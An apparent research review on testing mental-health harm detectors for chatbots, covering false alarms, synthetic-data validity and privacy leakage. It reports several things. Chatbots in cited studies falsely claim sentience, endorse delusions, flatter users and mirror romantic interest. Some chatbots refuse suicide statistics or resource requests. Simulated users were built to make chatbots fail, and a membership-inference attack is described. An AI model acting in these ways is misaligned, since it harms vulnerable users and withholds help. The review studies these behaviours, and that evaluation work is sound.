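The three filters perform very differently on the synthetic messages, but their flags are about equally unreliable on the human-written ones. OpenAI's filter missed more than half of the synthetic crises, partly because it has no category for some of them, such as neglect. Only Nvidia's filter had higher specificity on the human-written messages than on the synthetic ones, and it had an advantage there because its training data included messages from Aegis.

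### Easy contrasts in medicine

Medical researchers call the second distortion spectrum bias. According to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, it arises when researchers recruit patients and healthy people separately. The patients tend to be "the sickest of the sick", which inflates sensitivity, and the controls tend to be the "healthiest of the healthy", which inflates specificity. The paper cites a review of 184 studies by Lijmer and colleagues, which found that this design overestimated diagnostic performance threefold compared with recruiting everyone from one population.

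That threefold figure refers to the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds of flagging a sick person multiplied by the odds of clearing a healthy one. A test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity has a ratio of 9 × 9 = 81. A third of that is 27, which corresponds to about 84% on both measures. The typical bias is therefore several percentage points. This is still serious when harm is rare, because most people are healthy and the share of them falsely flagged rises from 10% to 16%.

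Verily's synthetic test also has too few hard cases in both its crisis and harmless messages. Only 80 of the 900 crisis messages were classed as ambiguous, and at least one of those is fairly clear, from someone who is scared and "always walking on eggshells when he's around". If all nine misses were among these 80, the filter caught 89% of them. Its overall sensitivity would then drop to 92% in a population where 70% of crises were ambiguous. The harmless half barely tested specificity because it contained almost no messages that could be mistaken for a crisis, such as expressions of grief, dark jokes or mentions of old suicidal thoughts.

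Researchers can also create the bias by removing ambiguous cases from their data. *Spectrum Bias and Individual Strengths of SARS-CoV-2 Serological Tests* deliberately demonstrates this by removing the 241 borderline samples from a set of 856, leaving only clear positives and negatives. McKenzie and colleagues similarly dropped ambiguous messages from their tests of high-stakes probes, and Zhang and Ren kept only chat logs on which all five annotators agreed.

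Spectrum bias isn't always large. *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis* found that accuracy barely changed after excluding the four of its nine studies that had recruited separate control groups. But sensitivity in the remaining five studies was uncertain, with a plausible range of 59% to 92%. The test also detects the DNA of a bacterium that people with ordinary back pain don't have. Detecting harm is harder because harmless messages can contain exactly the same words as harmful ones.

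Sensitivity and specificity can also vary within the population a test is meant for. Elie and Coste (2008), in *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*, studied cervical smear tests in 1,781 women and found that age, the study setting and the result of a papillomavirus test each affected sensitivity or specificity. By analogy, a company shouldn't expect its harm detector to have the same specificity for teenagers, novelists and people in mourning.

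Researchers still recruit people with and without a condition separately because rare conditions leave few alternatives. Hyde, Ukoumunne and colleagues (2016), in *Methods for Evaluating Medical Tests and Biomarkers*, write that they had to do this for hearing tests in children starting school because prevalence was very low, even though the design can't give predictive values directly. Developers of harm detectors can defend balanced test sets on the same grounds, provided they don't present the share of flags that were correct in the test as a forecast of the share that will be correct in real use.

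### How rare the cases are

The most detailed public figures are still the estimates that OpenAI published in October 2025.

| Possible sign of harm on ChatGPT | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---:|---:|
| Suicidal thoughts, planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |

Platformer estimated that 560,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania each week. By February 2026, ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). If the rates were unchanged, about 630,000 people a week would show these possible signs, and about 1.35 million would be in each of the other two groups. OpenAI gave no new rates in that update or in its May 2026 post on recognizing context.

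Other services have higher rates. The audit of Ash found risk in 1% to 2.7% of conversations, and about 0.4% of the prompts and replies in IBM's internal chatbot logs concerned self-harm. Verily's projections, which assume a rate of 1%, therefore suit a mental health app better than a general-purpose chatbot. At a rate of 0.05%, about one in 17 of the filter's flags would be correct if its error rates matched those on synthetic data, and about one in 290 if they matched those on human-written messages.

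All of these rates depend on how a company defines and detects a case. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can significantly change numbers this low. If 0.05% of messages were truly suicidal and a classifier wrongly flagged another 0.05%, a raw count of its flags would double the apparent rate. OpenAI's two suicide figures also use different definitions. The user figure covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts.

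Confusing per-message rates with per-conversation rates can cause even larger errors. A filter that wrongly flags 0.8% of harmless messages would flag about 15% of harmless conversations containing 20 user messages, if its errors were independent (1 − 0.992²⁰). Someone who combined Verily's per-message error rates with a prevalence of 1% of conversations would expect 56% of flagged conversations to be real crises, when the true share could be about 6%. Errors within a conversation tend to occur together, so the actual share is probably between these two figures. A company that alerts others about its users should measure how many users it wrongly flags over a week or a month.

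### What AUROC leaves out

AUROC is the same whether crises make up half the messages or one in a million, so it doesn't show how many flags will be wrong.

A test set also inflates AUROC when too few of its harmless messages resemble crises. Suppose 20 of a test's 1,000 harmless messages are near misses, such as song lyrics about dying. A detector scores all 20 above every crisis and the other 980 below every crisis, so its AUROC is 0.98. If 10,000 real messages include 100 crises and 2% of the harmless messages are again near misses, the detector's 198 highest-scoring messages are all false alarms. If 10% of the harmless messages are near misses, the AUROC drops to 0.90 and the 990 highest-scoring messages are all false alarms.

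Sword Health reported MindGuard's AUROC in its announcement, but the larger model's false positive rate of 3.1% at 90% sensitivity is more useful. At that rate, if 1% of messages were unsafe, about 23% of the model's flags would be correct, compared with 53% in its role-played test, where 3.7% of turns were unsafe.

### How thresholds drift

Suppose a detector is trained on balanced data, where half of all messages are crises, and 90% of the messages it scores at 0.9 are crises. The odds that such a message is a crisis are 9 to 1. If only 1% of messages are crises in real use, the developer has to divide those odds by 99, which gives 1 to 11, or about an 8% chance. A score of 0.99 would mean a 50% chance. A threshold of 0.5 that worked well in a balanced test would therefore flag messages with as little as a 1% chance of being a crisis.

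This correction assumes that real crises and real harmless messages have the same score distributions as synthetic ones. In an invented example, scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Synthetic harmless messages average 0 and synthetic crises average 4, so a threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of the harmless messages and 95% of the crises. Real harmless messages average 0.5, because more of them mention something sad, and real crises average 3, because more people only hint at what is wrong. The same threshold flags 3.4% of these harmless messages and 75% of these crises. At 1% prevalence, the share of flags that are correct falls from 49% to 18%.

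A company can detect part of this drift without anyone reading messages. When nearly all messages are harmless, the share that the detector flags is close to its false positive rate. The share of flags that are correct can't exceed the prevalence of crises divided by the share of messages flagged. If 0.05% of messages are suicidal and the detector flags 0.3% of them all, at most one flag in six is correct, even if the detector catches every suicidal message. Measuring sensitivity still requires labelled crises, and someone would have to read thousands of conversations to find enough of them in a random sample.

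The company could raise the threshold until the number of flags is manageable, but it would miss more crises. Outsiders can't easily tell where a company has set its threshold. Common Sense Media says it doesn't know how often OpenAI's systems fail to send parental alerts for ChatGPT for Teens, or how long the alerts take.

### What a false alarm costs

Many false alarms will go to people who are distressed but not in danger, because their messages look more like those of someone in crisis than a billing question does. In *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, Saltz and Leibowicz (2026) argue that a chatbot that cuts off a conversation may effectively abandon the user, which can itself be harmful. They add that many people avoid disclosing suicidal thoughts because they fear involuntary hospitalization, and that emergency intervention can be especially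 risky for minority groups at higher risk of police violence. Someone who mentions an old suicide attempt and gets an alarmed response may say less the next time.

Excessive caution can also block useful information. Saltz and Leibowicz cite RAND Corporation research in which Gemini did not directly say how many people in the United States die by suicide each year, and ChatGPT declined to name the best online resources for someone with suicidal thoughts. The study tested chatbots' replies, not detectors, but a detector that triggers refusals would affect users in the same way.

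Even a correct flag is weak evidence that someone is about to die. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, who co-founded the first suicide prevention centre, as saying that of every hundred people at high risk, only three or four die by suicide over the next couple of years. Drastic responses therefore call for care, though the rest may still need help.

### Cheap follow-up

Supporters of sensitive detectors reply that a false alarm matters little if the response is mild. A company should respond when the expected benefit exceeds the expected cost:

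*p* × benefit in a real crisis > (1 − *p*) × cost of a needless response

Here *p* is the chance that the flagged case is a real crisis. If showing a helpline panel to someone in crisis does 200 times as much good as showing it needlessly does harm, the panel is worthwhile whenever *p* exceeds about 0.5%. If a warranted message to a parent does only three times as much good as an unwarranted one does harm, *p* has to exceed 25%. These ratios are invented, but they show why a filter could be acceptable for panels and unacceptable for alerts to parents if only 7% of its flags are correct. The rule applies to each flagged case separately, so a case with *p* below the threshold doesn't justify action even if the average *p* is above it.

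Anthropic's classifier on claude.ai shows a crisis banner when it detects possible suicidal thoughts or a fictional scenario centred on suicide or self-harm. Anthropic accepts a trigger this broad for a response this mild. A novelist can ignore the banner, which also gives a phone number to someone using fiction to talk about themselves.

A second check before stronger responses can remove many false alarms. At its error rates on human-written messages, Verily's filter would flag 98 real crises and 1,396 false alarms. A second check that keeps 95% of the crises and dismisses 95% of the false alarms would leave about 93 crises and 70 false alarms, so 57% of the remaining flags would be correct. But the messages the filter wrongly flagged are probably harder than average to classify, and two language models trained on similar text may well make the same mistakes. If the second check dismisses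 only 70% of the false alarms, 419 remain and 18% of the remaining flags are correct.

Verily's researchers conclude that even the best filters will produce many false alarms, and they recommend having people review the alerts. OpenAI has people review alerts for Trusted Contact, but ChatGPT warns the user of a possible notification before the review, so a false alarm can frighten someone even if the reviewers dismiss it. Pulitzer Center found that staff time at OpenAI is also limited.

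Asking a gentle question does less harm than either. Crisis services train members of the public as "gatekeepers", who ask whether someone is thinking of hurting themselves and then direct them to help. Saltz and Leibowicz report that one person they consulted asked whether chatbots could do this. The question can help a user who only hinted at suicidal thoughts to talk about them, and it lets a user who was quoting a song say so. But a company can't safely drop the flag when a user answers "no", since, as Insel points out, most people who die by suicide deny suicidal intent when asked. A grieving user whose messages repeatedly trigger the detector may have to answer the same question every evening, so the company needs to count how often it asks each person.

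## Whether dependence and shared delusions can be simulated

An error rate is meaningful only if someone can tell which cases are harmful. Clinicians can usually tell when a message is about taking an overdose tonight, but often can't for relational harms, such as dependence on a chatbot or a delusion that a user and a chatbot build together. A developer can still ask a language model to write a dependent user's messages, but has little to check them against.

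### Why relational harms are hard to label

A single message rarely reveals dependence, and even months of late-night chats may look the same whether the user is a lifelong night owl or has stopped seeing friends. Delusions are also hard to recognize from a single statement. Psychiatrists define a delusion as a fixed belief that persists despite contrary evidence, so a reader has to see how the user responds to a challenge, which a chatbot that agrees with everything never provides.

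The chatbot's replies are also part of the problem, and the same supportive reply can help one user and hurt another. In the *Peer Review File* for a 2026 study of chatbots and mental health, a reviewer notes that validating a person's emotions is a foundation of good therapy for psychosis, but validating their beliefs can be harmful. The reviewer adds that most people who don't know how obsessive-compulsive disorder works respond to it with reassurance, which can keep the disorder going.

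Researchers also disagree about what to count. OpenAI considers attachment concerning when it damages the rest of the user's life. Other projects count conversations that a model classifies as "parasocial" (showing a one-sided attachment to a character), individual affectionate messages, or stages of addiction taken from psychiatry. The same chat could therefore count as harmful under one definition but not another.

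### What the user says, what the chatbot does and what happens later

A detector for relational harm could have any of three targets.

| Target | Example | Who can supply the label | Can a synthetic chat have a true label? |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user says | The user calls the chatbot their only friend | Anyone who reads the chat | Yes |
| What the chatbot does | The chatbot claims to have feelings | Anyone who reads the chat | Yes |
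| What later happens to the user | The user stops seeing friends | The user or their family, weeks later | No |

A simulated user has no friendships outside the chat and no life after it ends. If a synthetic chat is labeled "became dependent", a developer or a model chose that outcome, and nobody can check whether a real person who wrote the same messages would have become dependent.

Suppose, for example, that 20 of 1,000 real users become dependent. Twelve of those 20 call the chatbot their only friend, and so do 98 of the other 980, mostly as a joke or during a bad week. The phrase is six times as common among dependent users (60% compared with 10%), but only 12 of the 110 people who use it, or 11%, are dependent.

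A model writing synthetic users might have 95% of the dependent users and 1% of the others use the phrase, making it 95 times as common among dependent users. Even after the developer corrected for how rare dependence is, a detector trained on those chats would estimate a 66% chance of dependence for anyone who used the phrase. Only following real users over time could show that the true chance is 11%.

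### Logs from people who reported delusions

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied 391,562 messages from 19 users who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Some users responded to a survey that the team advertised on social media, through public announcements and by word of mouth. Others came through referrals from journalists or through the Human Line Project, which supports people who have suffered emotional harm from AI. The team excluded logs that showed no evidence of delusions.

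The median conversation had 14 messages but the average had about 82, so a small number of very long conversations account for much of the text. Most of the chats were with OpenAI's GPT-4o.

The team read samples of the logs, drew up 53 codes for what users and chatbots did, and cut them to 28. User codes include expressing romantic interest and treating the chatbot as a person. Chatbot codes include claiming to have feelings, telling the user that their ideas have historic significance, and endorsing a delusion. A Gemini 3 model scored each message from 0 to 10 on how well it fitted each code, using the three previous messages as context. Most codes required a score of seven to count as a match, but those about self-harm and violence required a nine.

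By this measure, 15.5% of users' messages showed delusional thinking, and 21.2% of the chatbots' messages misrepresented the chatbot as sentient. Users and chatbots also seemed to respond to each other. In the three messages after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it too, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience.

Both behaviours were more common in long conversations. Moore and colleagues measured this with a regression that predicts how many messages remain after any given one:

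log(messages remaining) = *a* + *b* × (code present) + *c* × (relative position)

Conversations continued for more than twice as many messages after a message expressing romantic interest as after other messages. They continued for over 50% more messages after a false claim of sentience.

This is a correlation, as the researchers acknowledge, and doesn't show that declaring love prolongs a conversation. If relative position means the fraction *p* of the conversation that is already over, a conversation of *L* messages has *L* × (1 − *p*) messages remaining, so at any given *p* the regression compares long conversations with short ones. People who are attached to a chatbot may both talk longer and declare love more often.

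To check Gemini's labels, the team drew ten messages that it had marked with each code and ten at random, for 560 in total. Three researchers labelled each message. Their agreement with one another was moderate to substantial (kappa = 0.61), and Gemini's agreement with the majority was slightly lower (0.57). Gemini did barely better than chance (0.08) at judging whether a chatbot had misrepresented its abilities. Two researchers also read every message that Gemini had marked for suicidal or violent thoughts, and confirmed 69 of 81 for suicidal thoughts but only 82 of 133 for violent ones.

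As in the audit of Ash, nobody knows how many cases the model missed, because ten random messages per code will almost never include something as rare as a mention of suicide.

The logs would also make a poor training set by themselves. All 19 contain delusions, so a detector would have no harmless logs for comparison. One participant started using the chatbot to write fiction and ended up believing it was a sentient version of a character. A novelist's log could contain many of the same messages. Moore and colleagues say their codes describe what happened to these users and can't be used to tell delusional chats from others. They also had no diagnoses or measured mental health outcomes, and they won't release the logs in full.

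### Affective use and loss of autonomy

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, covered a much larger and more ordinary group of users. The researchers built 25 classifiers, each of which is a question put to a language model. Five cover broad themes: loneliness, vulnerability, self-esteem, problematic use and potential dependence. The other twenty look for specific behaviour, such as a user seeking support or a chatbot using a pet name. A specific classifier runs only if a related broad one has already flagged the conversation, so when the broad classifiers miss a conversation, the specific behaviour in it goes undetected too.

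The team ran the classifiers on more than 3 million conversations without anyone reading them, which protected users' privacy but meant nobody could check the labels. Instead, the researchers tested each classifier on what they call "a small set of internal conversation examples", and found that the results correlated with users' answers to a survey. They say the classifiers are suitable for describing overall patterns but not for judging individual interactions with high precision. A harm detector has to judge individuals, so it would need a stricter check.

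False alarms also build up over long conversations, as they would with Verily's filter. Phang and colleagues applied the specific classifiers message by message and flagged a whole conversation if any message in it was flagged, so longer conversations were more likely to be flagged by mistake. They adjusted for this bias in an appendix. The bias is a particular problem for relational harms, because the longest conversations are often the ones that matter most.

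In the second part of the study, 981 people used different versions of ChatGPT under different instructions for 28 days and answered questionnaires about loneliness, socializing, emotional dependence and problematic use. The researchers could therefore compare people's chats with what those people reported about their own lives, which synthetic data can't provide. People who used ChatGPT very heavily reported more dependence. But participants could choose how much to chat, so heavy use may have caused dependence or resulted from it. Four weeks is also a short time to study a harm that can take months to develop.

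Affective use is not necessarily harmful. According to Moore and colleagues, Anthropic estimated that 2.9% of conversations with Claude were affective, a category that includes emotional support, advice and companionship. Many of those conversations presumably helped the user. Moore and colleagues advise caution about any such percentage based on a model's labels and recommend checking the labels by hand.

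Loss of autonomy is even harder to define. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (Zhu, Coifman and Jin, 2026) collected 2,428 posts from two Reddit communities, one about the dangers of AI and one about chatbot addiction. Most posts in its category "Autonomy and Sense of Control" are about AI systems that pursue the wrong goals or threaten humanity, and the rest are about privacy. Posts about addiction and dependence are in a different category. A detector trained on these labels would learn to recognize people who worry about powerful AI and would probably miss someone who lets a chatbot make all their decisions.

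### Thirty dialogues that Claude wrote and judged

*Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots* (2025), a small study, shows how easy a synthetic test of relational harm can be. Claude wrote the study's 30 dialogues, each 20 messages long. In ten, the user formed a parasocial relationship with the chatbot. In another ten, the chatbot was sycophantic, meaning it flattered the user or agreed too readily, but no such relationship formed. The last ten had neither feature. Claude Opus 4.1 then read each dialogue one message at a time and, after each message, judged five times whether the relationship was parasocial.

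| Votes needed to flag a dialogue | Parasocial flagged (of 10) | Sycophantic flagged (of 10) | Neutral flagged (of 10) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All five | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| At least three | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| At least one | 10 | 9 | 3 |

The perfect score in the top row is weak evidence. The detector caught 10 out of 10 and raised 0 false alarms out of 20, but even on more dialogues of the same kind, its true sensitivity could be as low as 74% and its false positive rate as high as 14%. Models from the same family also wrote and judged the dialogues, so the dialogues and the judgments may reflect the same assumptions about how a parasocial relationship sounds.

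A bigger problem is that the simulated users show attachment too early. According to the paper, parasocial cues often emerge gradually, but Claude detected every parasocial dialogue within about the first three messages. It flagged one from the opening message, in which the user says that the media lies and the chatbot is the only source they trust. A model that has 20 messages to show an attachment apparently shows it at once. The test therefore gives no information about users who become attached over two months.

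### From 18 reported cases to 2,160 scenarios

Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*, collected 18 reported cases in which a chatbot had contributed to serious harm, three each for addiction, anorexia, depression, homicide, psychosis and suicide. GPT-5 summarized what the chatbot had done in each case and what had happened to the user. It then wrote five variations of every case for each of 24 combinations of age, sex and income, which gave 2,160 scenarios (18 × 24 × 5).

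For each scenario, GPT-5 wrote all of the user's messages in advance, following stages that psychiatrists use to describe how a condition progresses. The researchers sent these messages to four chatbots, producing 157,054 message-reply pairs. GPT-5-mini graded whether each reply after the opening stage improved the user's situation, worsened it or made no difference. It graded 37% of these replies as making the situation worse.

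One addiction scenario follows a young girl who talks to a chatbot at bedtime. Early on, she calls it her secret best friend because it remembered her puppy's name. By the last stage, she is crying, struggling to breathe and threatening to smash her iPad unless the chatbot comes back. The conversations average about 18 user messages, so each one fits a long decline into roughly the length of an evening's chat.

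The girl also can't react to anything the chatbot says. She thanks it for remembering the puppy even if it never mentioned the puppy, and she breaks down at the end even if it spent the whole conversation encouraging her to play with friends. The data can show how a chatbot replies to someone at each stage of dependence, but not whether a better reply would have prevented the next stage.

GPT-5-mini's grades have a related weakness. The researchers withheld the earlier messages so that the model would judge each reply independently, but they gave it the scenario description, including the expected outcome. A cheerful reply about a puppy looks worse to a grader that has been told the girl will become addicted. This may partly explain why one group of 2,420 "worsening" replies consists of light-hearted conversation, mostly from addiction scenarios and mostly from the first stage after the opening.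 A detector in use has to judge such messages without being given the outcome. The researchers also didn't compare the grades with clinicians' judgements, which they leave for future work.

### SimAI's network of causes

The scripted girl follows a fixed sequence of messages. *SimAI* (Li, Narang and colleagues, 2026) attempts to give simulated patients a psychology that determines how they respond. GPT-5 expanded 516 published psychotherapy case reports into 3,096 patient profiles. For each profile, a model called the Observer draws a network of situations, thoughts, emotions, behaviours and bodily sensations, with arrows from causes to effects. For example, anxiety may lead a patient to avoid talking about their problems, which deepens their isolation and makes the anxiety worse.

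A second model, the Actor, plays the patient. During training, it has several conversations based on the same network, and the Observer tries to reconstruct the network from each one. Every conversation gets a score:

score = similarity(reconstructed network, original network)

Training then steers the Actor towards conversations like the high-scoring ones. Between 1% and 16% of the arrows start hidden and can emerge as the conversation touches on them.

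Thirty mental-health professionals and trainees tested SimAI. Each wrote a profile for a condition they knew how to treat, then interviewed SimAI and three other simulators for 15 minutes each without knowing which was which. SimAI had the highest average rating for authenticity, at 4.60 out of 5, and also led on resemblance and on two measures of usefulness for training. But it scored 3.87 on staying consistently in role, compared with 4.47 for the best alternative. This would matter for simulating dependence, because a developer would have to follow the same simulated person for weeks.

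SimAI's design also suits gradual disclosure better than gradual change, because the patient reveals more of the underlying network during a conversation but the network stays the same. Simulating a user who becomes dependent would need a network that changes, with a new arrow from loneliness to the chatbot and weaker arrows from loneliness to friends. The high realism ratings come from 15-minute interviews, so they show only that the patients are convincing for that long. Li and colleagues say that these ratings don't establish that the networks match what drives real patients, and they call for comparisons with data on people over time.

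They also used SimAI to test chatbots for risks related to psychosis, with 42 simulated users in long conversations. GPT-4o behaved most dangerously and Claude Opus 4.5 most safely, with Gemini 3 Pro in between. The failures included agreeing too much with harmful reasoning and making false claims about the chatbot's abilities. Psychologists had also found these failures by playing users themselves. The results are useful evidence about how chatbots behave, but not about how often real users develop delusions.

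### The 810 conversations in *Nature Medicine*

The most thoroughly checked simulation is SIM-VAIL, which Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) describe in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*. *Nature Medicine* published it in August 2026, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns*. SIM-VAIL simulates 30 types of user by combining five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) with six intentions, including seeking agreement with a distorted belief and relying on the chatbot emotionally.

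Three psychiatrists wrote the profiles, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the users. The researchers instructed it to stay in character but also to plan messages likely to make the chatbot fail. Each of the 30 users talked to each of nine chatbots three times, for 810 conversations. A conversation ended after ten exchanges, or earlier if Claude decided the chatbot had failed. The researchers describe the users as approximations that they did not calibrate to real patients.

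The results suggest that harm depends on the user. Simulated users with obsessive-compulsive disorder generally received less worrying replies than the others, except when they sought dependence or help with risky actions. Psychologically healthy simulated users with the same six intentions received less worrying replies than vulnerable ones. Worrying behaviour also increased as conversations went on, most steeply with users who had mania or psychosis.

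A model judge scored the replies, and its measured accuracy depended heavily on the test. When the researchers told a chatbot to write clearly good and clearly bad replies, the judge separated them with a median AUROC of 0.98. On replies from the actual conversations, its scores correlated at only 0.49 with the ratings of 27 doctors. Disagreement among the doctors limited that figure, since two doctors' ratings of the same reply correlated at just 0.41. If the doctors' errors were independent, even a perfect judge's scores would correlate at only about 0.64 (√0.41) with one doctor's ratings. The low agreement therefore mostly reflects how hard the replies are to rate.

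The doctors rated 80% of the simulated users' messages as broadly plausible or genuine. But each doctor saw one message and one reply at a time, so none assessed whether a relationship was becoming unhealthy. None of the ten who gave a specialty was a psychiatrist. One of the psychiatrists who had written the profiles scored 270 whole conversations and agreed fairly well with the judge.

Weilnhammer and colleagues argue that chatbots and users can get into loops in which supportive replies make a vulnerability worse. A reviewer of the first version objected that rising scores don't prove a loop, since a chatbot might escalate whatever the user says. The researchers responded with two experiments. In the first, they softened the user's message just before the first seriously worrying reply, and the chatbot's next reply became safer. In the second, they replaced the worrying reply with a safer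 one, and the chatbot's later replies stayed safer for at least five exchanges, by about 0.4 points on a ten-point scale.

The experiments satisfied the reviewer and show that a chatbot's behaviour depends on earlier messages from both sides, but they didn't measure whether the user got better or worse. The chatbot may have stayed safer partly because it was following the example of its own rewritten reply. A model instructed to provoke failures played the user, so the user's reactions are weak evidence of how a real person would respond. The same reviewer pointed out that people in some recent tragedies had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot, far more than ten.

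### What reporters notice and who volunteers

Scenarios based on news reports reflect what the press considers worth reporting. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues describe six of their 18 cases in detail, and five of those ended in a death. Milder harm, such as drifting away from two friends and sleeping badly, is unlikely to make the news, and the researchers acknowledge that many incidents go unreported. GPT-5 changed the users' ages, incomes and circumstances but kept the harmful pattern from each case, so all 2,160 scenarios are variations on the same 18 cases.

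Volunteers' logs tend to leave out people who still believe the chatbot is conscious, because those who share their chats for a study of harmful chatbots have usually realized that something went wrong. The Reddit posts have the same bias. About 13% of the posts in Zhu and colleagues' table concern relapse, recovery or support, and people rarely write about recovering from a habit that they don't consider a problem. Relatives can fill part of the gap. They supplied some of the logs that Moore and colleagues studied, and one of the 19 users had died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

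The logs and the press-based scenarios also overlap, because some of the 19 users had already appeared in prominent news stories. A pattern found in both may therefore come from the same few people.

### Claims of sentience compared with growing dependence

A chatbot's claim to be sentient seems relatively easy to simulate, because the evidence is in the text and a developer can use the same chatbot that real users talk to. The simulated user only has to prompt the behaviour. The same goes for pet names, declarations of love and telling users that their ideas will change history. The developer should test the full product, because Weilnhammer and colleagues accessed the chatbots without the memory and extra safeguards that real users may get. False claims about a chatbot's abilities are harder to label, as Gemini's kappa of 0.08 suggests, because the reader has to know what the chatbot can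 do.

Users' statements about the chatbot are somewhat harder. A model can write many versions of "I know you're alive in there", and readers can agree on what the words mean, but real users may phrase the idea in ways the model wouldn't. Readers also have to decide whether the user is serious or role-playing.

A developer could test for a shared delusion by having the chatbot present contrary evidence. A real user's response would help show how fixed the belief is, but a simulated user keeps or drops the belief according to its instructions and training. Synthetic chats are therefore better for training a detector to recognize when a chatbot is endorsing an implausible belief than to recognize when a user can no longer give one up.

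Growing dependence is the hardest to simulate because it is a change in the user's life, and much of the evidence may never appear in the chat. To test a detector for it, a company would need users who agreed to share several months of chats and regularly answer questions about their sleep, their friends and whether they had tried to cut down on using the chatbot. The company could then check whether the detector's score in March predicted how the users were doing in June. Without such data, a detector can count how often a chatbot declares its love, but nobody can say how many of the users it flags are dependent.

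## Whether synthetic text protects the people it was made from

Testing a detector for dependence would require months of users' chats and questionnaire answers, which would be among the most sensitive records a company could hold. Synthetic conversations seem to avoid exposing those records, since a company could publish synthetic chats that resemble its users' and keep the originals private. How well this protects users depends mostly on whether the model that wrote the synthetic chats had access to the real ones.

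### Text made with and without real records

*How to DP-fy Your Data* (Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a guide written mostly by Google researchers, calls it a dangerous misconception that synthetic data is inherently private. It distinguishes methods that use no real data from methods that do.

MindGuard's training conversations belong to the first group because they were made without patient records, unless a clinician put a real patient's story into a scenario. Text like this can't expose the users of a particular clinic or app. The model that generates it may still repeat something it memorised in training, such as a forum post, but it could do that for anyone who uses it.

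Ponomareva and colleagues write that without real data, it can be very hard to generate text that preserves the properties of real text, or even to check whether it does. Synthetic conversations made without real data, which are the safest for privacy, are therefore also the most likely to leave out how real users write.

Real text can enter the second kind in three ways. A developer can fine-tune a model on real records, include records in the prompt as examples, or ask a model to rewrite a record as a new conversation. With fine-tuning, the risk comes from memorisation. Training rewards a model for predicting the next word, and one way to predict a passage well is to store it. A model is more likely to store passages that appear many times.

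In *Privacy-Preserving Generation of Clinical Narratives from Medical Terminologies*, Wu, Schlegel and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model would reproduce personal details from its training data. They planted five sets of details, such as names, addresses and dates of birth, in a collection of hospital notes, repeating each set 100 times. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model reproduced three of the five sets in its synthetic notes. A hundred repeats is an extreme test, but someone who opens every chat with the same sentence could reach that number in a few months.

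### Copied passages

Copied passages are the easiest leak to look for. Researchers search for exact matches, measure word overlap with ROUGE, or check how close each synthetic text's embedding is to that of the nearest real text. Even a short copied phrase can identify someone. Alshaikhdeeb and colleagues give the example of a note saying that the accident was widely reported in the press. They conclude that automatic measures can't fully guarantee privacy and that people also need to check the text.

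Iglesias, Bello-Orgaz and colleagues (2026), in *Fidelity, Diversity, and Privacy*, generated synthetic reports based on real ones from a psychiatric emergency clinic in Madrid. For each of 94 diagnostic codes, they showed three language models ten real reports and asked for ten new ones. Word overlap with the real reports was very low, with ROUGE-L scores of about 0.06 to 0.07 out of 1. But between 2.3% and 10% of each model's reports had an embedding almost identical to that of a real report.

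Iglesias and colleagues nevertheless concluded that all three models preserved patients' privacy, because the average distance from a synthetic report to the nearest real one was well above their cut-off for plagiarism. But a high average doesn't rule out leaks, because some synthetic reports can still be near-copies of real ones. Each model wrote 940 reports, ten per code, so the rates imply roughly 20 to 90 near-copies per model. These may be harmless, because the real reports averaged only 48 characters, little more than the name of a diagnosis, which many patients could share.

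*An Energy-Driven Framework for Privacy-Aware Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) points out that, for records in tables, a match between a synthetic record and a real one doesn't prove memorisation, because different people can have the same values, and that the absence of matches doesn't prove privacy.

*The DCR Delusion* (2025), also about tables, found that tests based on the distance to the closest real record consistently missed leaks, including values that only one person had. One identifying detail hardly affects the distance when everything else in the record is different. *Neighborhood Watch* (2026) also reports that attacks can succeed even when distance measures suggest the data is safe. The same could happen with chats. A synthetic chat could give the Ash user's code of shapes and colours for suicidal thoughts to a person with a different job, family and problem. Most measures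 would score this chat as far from the original, but a friend who knew the code would recognize it.

### Finding out who was in the data

Membership inference is an attack that tests whether a given person's record was among the data used to make a model or dataset. If the data came only from users whom clinicians had confirmed as suicidal, learning that someone's record was included reveals that the person was confirmed as suicidal.

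Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025), in *The Canary's Echo*, ran such attacks using only synthetic text. They planted about half of 1,000 test records in a training set of film reviews or news articles. They then fine-tuned a language model, Mistral-7B, on that set and had it write a synthetic set of the same size. The attacker had to work out which test records had been planted.

Their best attack counts pairs of words in the synthetic text. If *C* is a count and *V* is the number of different words, the estimated chance that one word follows another is

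P(next word | previous word) = (*C*(pair) + 1) / (*C*(previous word) + *V*)

Suppose the synthetic text has a vocabulary of 10,000 words and contains "black" 90 times. The estimated chance that the next word is "triangle" is 1/10,090 if "triangle" never follows "black" in the text, and 5/10,090 if it follows four times. The attacker multiplies these chances across the whole target record, then divides the result by the average from comparison datasets so that common phrases don't inflate the score. A high score suggests that the record was in the training data.

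The table gives the AUROC for telling planted records from the others, when the records were ordinary reviews or articles.

| What the attacker uses | Film reviews | News articles |
|---|---:|---:|
| The fine-tuned model's word probabilities | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Synthetic text, by word pairs | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Synthetic text, by closeness of embeddings | 0.59 | 0.57 |

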